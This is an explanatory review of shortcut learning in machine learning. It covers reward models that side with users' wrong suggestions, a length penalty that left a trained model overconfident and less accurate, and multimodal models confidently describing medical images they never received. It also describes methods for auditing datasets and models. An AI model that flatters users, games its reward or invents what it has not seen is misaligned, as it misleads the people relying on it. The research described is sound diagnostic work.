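| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
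| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion | 58% | almost 100% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% and 100%. The two Qwen models shared a training method, and the larger one sided with wrong suggestions about half as often, so size seems to help. But the AllenAI and Skywork models were the same size and both built on Llama 3.1, and the AllenAI model sided with wrong suggestions nearly twice as often, so the preference data or the training method must also matter.

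The researchers tried to remove each bias by finding and deleting the direction in the model's internal numbers that best separated, for example, wordy from short answers. This worked well for length, but for agreement it could not make the model side less with wrong suggestions without causing other damage, such as weakening its support for right ones. Agreement is hard to separate from quality because a user's agreement with an answer is often evidence that the answer is good.

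Removing the length bias can also create a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using one of the Skywork reward models and a penalty on length:

adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ at 0, training did not change the model's expressed confidence or accuracy. With λ at 4 or 8, the answers became shorter as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

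Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as training pressure shifting from length to confidence, much as reliance shifted from background to object in UrbanCars. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues' reward models chose right answers about 23% less often when those answers began with an expression of doubt. A simpler possibility is that a length penalty discourages doubt directly, even if the reward model has no preference for confidence, because phrases like "I'm not entirely sure, but" add tokens.

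Either way, a developer who checks the corrected reward model only on a fixed set of answers can miss the problem, because the language model then writes different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere. They surveyed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

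### Three ways of post-training on skewed data

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers marked individually as good or bad.

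They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. For instance, the good answers to questions about a document might all contain an irrelevant date. They trained 162 models in all, using nine such datasets and three sizes of Llama 3, from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The results depended more on the task than on the size of the model. DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic, and raising the share of spurious examples barely affected them. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions, getting about 40% to 48% correct compared with 30% to 34%. On some tasks, accuracy even rose slightly when 90% of the examples were spurious. Larger models may have been more robust overall, but Shuieh and colleagues call this inconclusive.

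One of the largest drops came when the good answer in the affected examples was always "no answer". This is closer to teaching the wrong task than to adding a shortcut, because a model that learned this pattern would be reproducing its training data accurately.

### Answers about images that are not there

Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can use the wording of a question as a shortcut and neglect the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested this by leaving the picture out. Across 20 categories, they wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to models from late 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions common in benchmark testing, the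 rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. Its most common answers included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers. If an upload fails, a user could get an alarming diagnosis with no warning that the model never received the image.

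Four models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, on average, across six standard benchmarks when tested without the images. That figure includes lucky guesses, since one benchmark has only yes-or-no questions and others have four or five options. The results for three benchmarks show how much guessing matters. Each cell gives accuracy without images, then with them.

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
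|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Without the images, all three models still did much better than guessing, so the text contains useful clues. But the gain from adding images roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Asadi and colleagues state that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them, but by these figures, that is false for Gemini 3 Pro on the microscopy and medicine benchmarks.

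In a further experiment, the researchers trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray dataset, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The training and test questions came from the same source, so the model could learn patterns in how they were written. The result shows that the benchmark is flawed, because a model can score well using clues in the text alone, but it doesn't show that the larger models use the same clues.

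Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy in most categories. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it answers as if it had an image. Or the model may simply answer more cautiously after that instruction.

They then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. The share removed overstates how many questions can be answered from the text alone, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. The remaining questions are also unusually hard. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on those left in MicroVQA with the images present, which is worse than guessing.

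Removing an image does not show how a model answers when it has one. The model may get the same answer from the text when the image is missing and from the image when it is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats a comparison of answers with and without the image only as indirect evidence of whether the model used it, and also tests whether the model's internal numbers carry the same information. Asadi and colleagues likewise do not claim that models never use images.

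### Whether scale removes shortcuts or makes them rarer

These results may mean that models trained at larger scale still rely on shortcuts, but that the shortcuts fail only on rarer combinations of features. If 5% of a collection's 5 million cow photographs have no grass, those 250,000 exceptions may be enough for a network to learn a cow's shape. But suppose five irrelevant cues each mislead in 5% of pictures, independently of one another. All five then mislead in only one or two of the 5 million, and a model could still fail on such pictures. If so, larger models should make fewer mistakes, and the remaining mistakes should occur in more unusual circumstances. The shrinking gap in CounterAnimal fits this explanation, as does the larger Qwen reward model's better resistance to wrong suggestions.

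The other reading is that models keep using a shortcut as long as it predicts the label. The camera experiments support this most directly, because with the amount of data fixed, the encoders' sensitivity rose with the strength of the link between camera and label. The nearly constant error ratio in CounterAnimal also supports it, as does the watermark in ImageNet's carton photographs, which misled networks trained on over a million pictures.

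Much of the other evidence that shortcuts persist comes from models trained on narrow data after broad data. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on a dataset with one template per domain, and π0 had already trained on large robot datasets before it learned to rely on the camera angle. In both cases, a broadly trained model picked up a new shortcut from a small, skewed dataset. These experiments provide little evidence about the shortcuts that remain after web-scale training, but they show that such training offers limited protection against learning new ones from later data.

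For cues already present in web data, the evidence suggests that scale reduces mistakes more than it reduces reliance on those cues. There is less evidence for recent systems, since the newest models in these experiments came out in late 2025, and the jump between two versions of Gemini shows that such results can change quickly.

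## Can tests of the data and the model reveal an unsuspected cue?

Most remedies for a shortcut start from a cue that somebody has already identified. Finding an unsuspected cue is harder. Checks for one examine the training data, the model's answers, or explanations of those answers.

No program can determine from the training examples alone whether a cue is spurious. Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. The cow and camel photographs, for example, would look the same if the task were to sort them by habitat. A check can list candidate cues or show that a model uses one, but a person who knows the task has to decide whether the cue is spurious.

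### Searching the data for missing combinations

In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) automated the search for combinations of attributes with too few examples. A user chooses the attributes, such as sex, race and marital status. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open, as in "widowed, Hispanic, any sex". The pattern's coverage is the number of records that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number is below a threshold. Asudeh and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 30 as a rule of thumb.

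If a dataset has too few widowed Hispanic people, it also has too few widowed Hispanic women, so listing both would be redundant. The search therefore reports only maximal uncovered patterns, which have too few examples even though every more general pattern has enough. Even this list can be too long to compute, as Asudeh and colleagues prove by constructing a dataset in which the number of such patterns grows exponentially. With 20 records and 20 yes-or-no attributes, their construction gives 184,776 patterns.

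Real datasets usually have far fewer. Asudeh and colleagues examined criminal records used to study reoffending and showed how poor coverage could lead a model to label every widowed Hispanic woman as highly likely to reoffend. A classifier with acceptable accuracy on a random test set could still do badly on minority groups, and filling the gaps in coverage improved its performance on those groups.

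This kind of audit can find a combination that nobody thought to check, but only among attributes that somebody recorded and selected. A person also has to dismiss combinations that hardly ever occur, such as teenagers with graduate degrees.

This search is a weak test for shortcuts, however. Asudeh and colleagues leave out the label, so in the cow and camel collection the search would cover only the ground, which is evenly split, and would find no gap. Including the animal would expose the two small groups. But even with the label included, the search would find no gap in Waterbirds, where the rarest group has 56 examples and the threshold is 30, yet networks trained on Waterbirds still rely on the background. How well a shortcut predicts the label depends on how unequal the groups are, which a minimum count does not measure.

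### Ranking attributes by utility and detectability

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, take the label into account. Their method, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives each recorded attribute two scores. The first, utility, is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

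They adjust this for chance agreement and scale it so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. Before the adjustment for chance, the ground would score 0.71 in the original cow and camel collection and 0 in the equalised one.

The other score, detectability, measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the input. Drenkow and colleagues train a separate model to predict the attribute, then compute the mutual information between its predictions and the true values on held-out examples. If the label affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray, they train one model for each label, because a single model for all labels could guess the attribute just by recognising the disease.

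An attribute is a risk only if both scores are high. A hospital's name might predict a disease, but an image model can't use it if nothing in the image indicates the hospital.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
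| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's dimensions ranked above every characteristic of the patient. Image size can indicate the type of camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, yet a network could still infer the original height. Few developers would think to check for this, so the result is good evidence that the method can reveal an unsuspected cue. Skin colour scored zero, which means only that it didn't predict malignancy in this collection. A model could still do worse on skin colours with few examples.

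Even a cue with a utility near 0.05 can considerably worsen a model's performance. To measure the effect of such cues, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial marker that a model could always detect and varied how often it matched the label. They then tested the trained models on images in which the marker always contradicted the label. At the utilities found for year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. If the two labels were equally common, a two-valued marker with a utility of 0.05 would match the label in only about 63% of images. This test is close to a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and their relationship with the label seldom reverses completely.

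The method also works on text and tables. In medical notes annotated for stigmatising language, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. Specialty can be a proxy for those characteristics, because all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In the records of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading.

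*Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the two scores, reports that they reliably identified artifacts almost too faint to see, in tests with hundreds of trained models. The scores can therefore expose cues that a person looking at the images would miss, if the dataset has a column for them. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their audit would have found known shortcuts, such as chest drains in X-rays, more efficiently than manual inspection did, though it would have needed records of which patients had a drain.

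The scores also don't show whether a trained model uses an attribute. Drenkow and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses for later tests of the model.

### Removing a pattern and measuring the change

A counterfactual test changes one feature of an input, keeps the correct answer fixed and measures how far the model's output moves. Someone first has to think of a feature to change. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give that job to a language model. Their main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The procedure has six steps:

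1. A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. Software and language models remove duplicates and repair or reject faulty code. On MNLI, this reduced 625 patterns to 172.
3. Statistical tests on 5,000 training examples keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. After further filtering and ranking, ten remain.
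4. A screening test checks whether the model under study gives the associated label unusually often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
6. The model under study answers both versions, and the researchers average the shift in probability:

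shift = P(associated label | edited text) − P(associated label | original text)

A pattern counts as causal if removing it lowers this probability by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned and tested two models on MNLI: BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model with more extensive pretraining. Nine of the ten patterns were causal for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and each pattern's classification was the same in all three training runs.

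The table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the associated label with and without the pattern, so a ratio of 1 would mean no association. The shifts are presumably for BERT, because RoBERTa's shifts were under three points for the patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Shift, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
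| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Used | Used |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Used | Not used |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Used | Not used |
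| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not shown | Not shown |

The data contained the same correlations for both models, but RoBERTa did not use three patterns that BERT used. A correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that a particular model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last pattern in the table, which had the highest odds ratio but failed the test for both models. This pattern is weaker evidence, because its average shift was larger than that of some patterns that passed. It occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect.

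The patterns can also define groups for retraining. HANS is a test set designed to catch models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Giving less weight to examples that the patterns explain raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, retraining the last layer with groups based on the patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. The published figure for hand-labelled groups is 70.1%.

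Most of what the procedure found on MNLI was already known, and Ravuru and Srivastava chose the models partly because earlier work had established their shortcuts. CivilComments is a better test of whether the procedure can discover unsuspected cues, because it had no access to the labels for the groups that comments mention. Its patterns still included terms for six of the eight groups. It also flagged insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points. This shows that the model uses these words but does not establish that they are spurious, since insults are part of what makes a comment toxic.

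The edits are another source of error. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. Editing two sentences so that they share at most two words also changes much else about them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this, and add that when several patterns occur together, the edit removes them all, so the shift measured for one pattern may overstate its effect. In a control experiment, they removed positive and negative words from film reviews while keeping the overall sentiment. The average shift was under one point and no pattern passed, so rewriting a text does not automatically change a model's answer.

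The procedure finds only cues that a line of code can express, which excludes topic, tone and most properties of images. For images, Alavi compares examples the model gets wrong or is unsure about with examples it classifies correctly and confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and any consistent difference in context becomes a candidate cue, which an image editor then removes or adds. Because any large edit may change the output, the method also makes placebo edits of the same type as a control, such as swapping one forest background for another.

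Given a library containing the correct edits for each benchmark, this method selected them and, on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, beat methods that use group labels. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than the correct edits did. The second result is a fairer test of whether the method can find an unsuspected cue, because in the first the library already contained the correct edits.

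Alavi's analysis also shows how testing one cue at a time can mislead. Suppose the core feature adds 1.0 to a model's score for the correct answer and two shortcuts add 0.6 each, for a total of 2.2. Reversing either shortcut lowers the score to 1.0, so the answer stays correct. Reversing both lowers it to −0.2, which makes the answer wrong. A tester who reversed one cue at a time and counted only changed answers would conclude that neither matters, but measuring the change in score would reveal both. Similarly, accuracy on UrbanCars fell far more when both cues were misleading than when only one was.

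### Maps of what influenced an answer

Edits require a candidate, and a saliency map can suggest one. It is a picture in which each pixel's brightness or colour represents that pixel's contribution to the model's answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output f(x) and works back through the model, dividing the output among the parts of the input so that the pixels' scores R add up to it:

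Σ Rₚ = f(x)

One study compared two models that recognised objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a well-known set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type of image classifier, and both were highly accurate. For photographs of horses, the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed before that the tag was so common in the horse photographs.

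The researchers then edited the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's "horse" answer but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the older model relied on the tag, as the maps had suggested.

Looking at every map by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically, which they call spectral relevance analysis. A person then examines each group instead of every image. For the older model's horse photographs, the groups corresponded to a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a source tag on upright images, and a source tag on wide images.

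The grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a cue, and changing it strongly affected the predictions. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Auditing the original photographs would not have revealed it either, because the padding was added later.

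A shortcut can stay hidden even when the maps are grouped. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that this may happen when a cue changes position, appears alongside different task features or occurs in only some images. In the horse photographs, one kind of tag was split between two groups because the images had different shapes. A tag whose position varied more could be spread over many groups, none distinctive enough to notice.

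### When the viewer does not know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled test of whether saliency maps find shortcuts dependably, as the horse example suggested. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. The "spurious" models then switched to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time, and the "normal" models less than 10%.

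They scored the similarity of maps on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. The table shows the results for four common kinds of map on hand X-rays with the tag.

| Map | Spurious model's map against an ideal one, tag present | Spurious against normal model, no tag | Normal model's map against the ideal one, tag present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
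| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The ideal map highlights only the tag. When the tag was present, the spurious models' maps were fairly close to this ideal, so they could support the suspicion that a model relied on the tag. But the normal models' maps also highlighted the tag, although those models did not rely on it. A highlighted tag is weak evidence unless an edit confirms that the model relies on it. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

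The middle column represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear warning in this situation. By their own scale, however, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two kinds of model. This difference is hard to use, because a developer usually has no normal model to compare theirs with.

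They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier. Among those who had not heard about possible spurious cues, the median rating for a model that relied on such a cue was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who knew of the possible cues, only one method, TCAV, lowered the median to 2. TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples, so it works best for people who already suspect the right cue.

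*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown cues effectively, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. The disagreement with Lapuschkin and colleagues' success is also smaller than it looks, because they examined images that contained the tag, compared maps across a whole class and then edited the images. A developer who looks at a few ordinary images has much less evidence.

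### Detection methods from 2026

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid some of the problems with saliency maps. A vision transformer divides an image into patches (196 in the networks studied) and represents each as a token. The method deletes one token at a time and records how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls. Many older methods instead cover a patch with grey or noise, and a network may react to the covering itself.

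To turn these measurements into a test for shortcuts, they use the bounding box, a rectangle that a person has drawn around the object:

M-TSI = largest influence of a token outside the box / largest influence of a token inside it

A value above 1 means the most influential patch is outside the object's box. The method found ImageNet photographs in which watermarks influenced the answer more than the object did.

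*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* compares three networks with the same design but different training methods. On images that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the network with ordinary supervised training, 0.68 for the one trained to reconstruct missing patches, and 0.35 for DINO, which learns without labels. This suggests the training method affects how much a network uses an object's surroundings.

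However, a high score can occur without a shortcut. The supervised network's highest class average among these images was 4.99, for space bars. A space bar is a small part of a keyboard, and the surrounding keys are reasonable evidence of what it is. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covered only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counted as background.

Kang and colleagues checked their method in two main ways. First, deleting the 20 patches it ranked highest reduced the supervised network's confidence by 0.20, compared with 0.11 for patches chosen by GradCAM, a popular kind of saliency map. This comparison favours their method because it ranks patches by that kind of reduction. Second, they added noise inside or outside the object on 4,375 images and compared the verdicts. The two tests agreed on 59% to 80% of images, depending on the network and the score. If each had independently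 cleared 70% of the images, they would have agreed on 58% by chance, so the low end of that range is not reassuring. The researchers acknowledge that they did not validate the scores against known shortcuts.

Deleting one patch at a time is also likely to miss a cue that is spread over many patches. If grass covers 100 patches, deleting one leaves 99, and the network's confidence may hardly change. The method should therefore be better at finding a compact cue, such as a watermark, than a background.

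Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, tested their method against known cues. They trained classifiers to recognise five types of sound, using recordings in which one type always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter or cars with male speech. Their procedure silences or masks short segments of a recording to find the ones that most affect the classifier's answer, then has six audio-language models describe those segments. Another language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of a class but not in other classes. A description counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

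Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, which the researchers took as evidence of a shortcut. For three of these four, the procedure correctly identified the sound as laughter, male speech or speaking. For the fourth, which had learned to recognise birds from recordings with wind, it reported only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier did not rely on its accompanying sound, a clock, and the procedure did not report one.

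This is a more convincing validation than agreement between two methods, because the researchers never specified which sounds to look for. But there were only five classifiers, and the bird case is ambiguous. A classifier trained without wind also did worse on the recordings without it, at 76% compared with 85%, so some of the drop may come from harder recordings. The descriptions can also be wrong, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a dog, so a person still has to listen to the segments.

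### What each check needs and what it misses

| Check | Needs | Can find | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage audit | Recorded attributes and a minimum count | Rare combinations nobody thought to count | Skewed groups that exceed the minimum |
| G-AUDIT | Recorded attributes and labels | Predictive attributes, even if people can't see them in the input | Unrecorded cues, and whether a model uses any of them |
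| UNMASK | A trained model, and language models to propose and edit | Text patterns the model uses | Topic, style and patterns too rare to test |
| Grouped saliency maps | A trained model and a person to inspect the groups | Visible cues in a consistent place | Blur, and cues that move around |
| Token removal | A vision transformer and a box around each object | Compact cues outside the object | Cues inside the box, and probably broad backgrounds |
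| Captioned audio segments | A trained classifier and several captioning models | Recurring sounds that a caption can name | Sounds the captions describe vaguely or wrongly |

None of these checks requires a developer to suspect the cue in advance, but each can find only certain kinds of cue. The camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied are spread thinly over the whole picture, so they would probably not be recognisable on a saliency map. G-AUDIT could find them if the files recorded the camera or the compression settings. The source tag on the horse photographs was plain on a saliency map, but an audit would not find it unless someone had recorded it.

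A sensible approach is to find candidate cues with audits and maps, then test each candidate with edits and compare the results with those of placebo edits. The edit tests also help identify false alarms. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, the maps for the normal models highlighted the tag, but those models would have passed the edit test.

Requiring several checks to agree can also help, though it makes weak shortcuts easier to miss. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 detectors that look for shortcuts in the numerical descriptions networks produce from images. Three of them raised false alarms on artificial data with no shortcut. Requiring at least seven to agree removed the false alarms, but the same rule would have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detected.

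## Can a feature be traced to the training examples that taught it?

An edit test can show that a model relies on a source tag or a patch of grass, but not how many training examples produced that reliance. Two models might rely equally on an animal's shape even though one learned to do so from thousands of varied photographs and the other from a few pictures of a single herd. Training data attribution, which scores each example's effect on the model, is the most direct way to tell these cases apart.

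The obvious method is to retrain the model without each example in turn and measure what changes. For Waterbirds, that would take 4,795 extra training runs, one for each photograph. For a large language model, even one extra run is usually too expensive. So researchers either estimate the effect of a removal without retraining, or retrain on a limited number of subsets and fit a formula to the results.

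### Estimating a removal without retraining

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and researchers brought them to neural networks in 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the reasoning. If one training example z counted slightly more in the average loss, the model's weights would shift, and that shift would change the loss on a test example. The rate of change is

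influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss on z rises as that weight increases.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each entry of the average gradient changes as each weight moves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull from z into a shift in the weights. The shift is small in directions where the training data already constrain the weights tightly.
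- ∇L(test)ᵀ is the gradient of the loss on the test example, written as a row so that the product is a single number.

A negative score means giving z more weight would lower the test loss, so z is helpful. A positive score means z is harmful. Removing z from a set of n examples is roughly the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so the estimated change in test loss is the score multiplied by −1/n.

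Most of the computation goes into the Hessian, a matrix that has p² entries for a model with p weights and takes about p³ steps to invert. For a million weights, that is a trillion entries and a quintillion steps. EK-FAC, the approximation that made the method usable on large language models, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's matrix from two much smaller ones.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss. Neural networks have many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the curvature. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the score then estimates the result of a small adjustment that keeps the model close to its present weights and outputs, rather than the result of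 full retraining.

*Datamodels* (2022) takes the retraining route. Its researchers trained many networks on random subsets of the data and, for each test image, fitted a formula that predicts the network's output from the subset alone:

predicted output = Σ θᵢ × (1 if example i was in the subset, otherwise 0)

The coefficient θᵢ is the average contribution of example i. To check the formula on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100 networks on each of several new subsets and averaged their outputs. The formula's predictions matched these averages almost perfectly. This is good evidence that, for random subsets, the effects of individual photographs are largely additive. But the method needs many complete training runs, which makes it impractical for the largest models.

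### One informative example or nine

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses an example that can be solved by hand. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂. The second feature is zero in every training example except (0, c), whose answer is c, so only that example provides evidence about x₂'s effect on the answer.

The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Ridge regression chooses the weights by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty λ on large weights:

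½ Σ (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

The best second weight is c² / (c² + λ). When c = 1 and λ = 1, this weight is 1/2, half its true value. For a test point that has only the second feature, the prediction splits exactly into contributions from the training examples, and the example (0, c) contributes all of it.

Bacha and George consider only one informative point, but the same algebra works for k copies of it. The weight becomes k / (k + 1), which is 0.9 for nine copies. The extended example also shows how well influence functions work as the evidence for a feature grows.

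| Copies of the informative point | Second weight | Real drop without one copy | Influence function's estimate | Real drop without any copies | Sum of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The estimate for a single removal is least accurate when the feature rests on one example, where it is half the real drop. Removing an example also removes the curvature it contributed, and the formula leaves this out. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by dividing each estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's share of the curvature. With one copy, h is 1/2 and the corrected estimate is 0.5, which equals the real drop. They tested the correction on simple classifiers for images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and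 5% of the training examples. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled estimates were close to it. The difference was largest when a model had about as many weights as training examples, or more.

Rescaling does not correct the last column. Removing all nine copies lowers the weight by 0.9, but the nine estimates add up to only 0.09, or 0.1 after rescaling. Each copy seems dispensable because the other eight can replace it. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their sums are accurate if different examples affect the weights in mostly separate directions, but copies affect them in the same direction. Low scores on every example can therefore mean either that the examples have nothing to do with the feature or that so many of them support it that removing any one makes little difference.

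Splitting the prediction into contributions avoids this problem. Each of the nine copies then gets 0.1, and the contributions add up to the full 0.9.

### Which part of a training image mattered

A high attribution score for a photograph of a cow does not show whether the model learned from the cow or the grass. Bacha and George therefore combine data attribution with saliency maps in a method they call training feature attribution. They first score each training image by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the test image's gradient. The cosine is close to 1 if a training step on one image would also lower the loss on the other, and negative if the step would raise that loss. They then calculate how much this score would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, which gives a saliency map of the training image.

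The map depends on the test image. When a training photograph contained both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person for a test image of a person and the dog for a test image of a dog.

In their main demonstration, Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows. A standard saliency map of one of these test images mostly highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint that the missing square had caused the error. No map of that image could have shown the square, because the square wasn't in it.

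The training images with the highest scores were sheep with the square, and the maps of those images highlighted the square more than the animal. The maps are evidence that the network learned from the square. The ranking by itself adds little, because any list of sheep from the altered training images would have shown the square.

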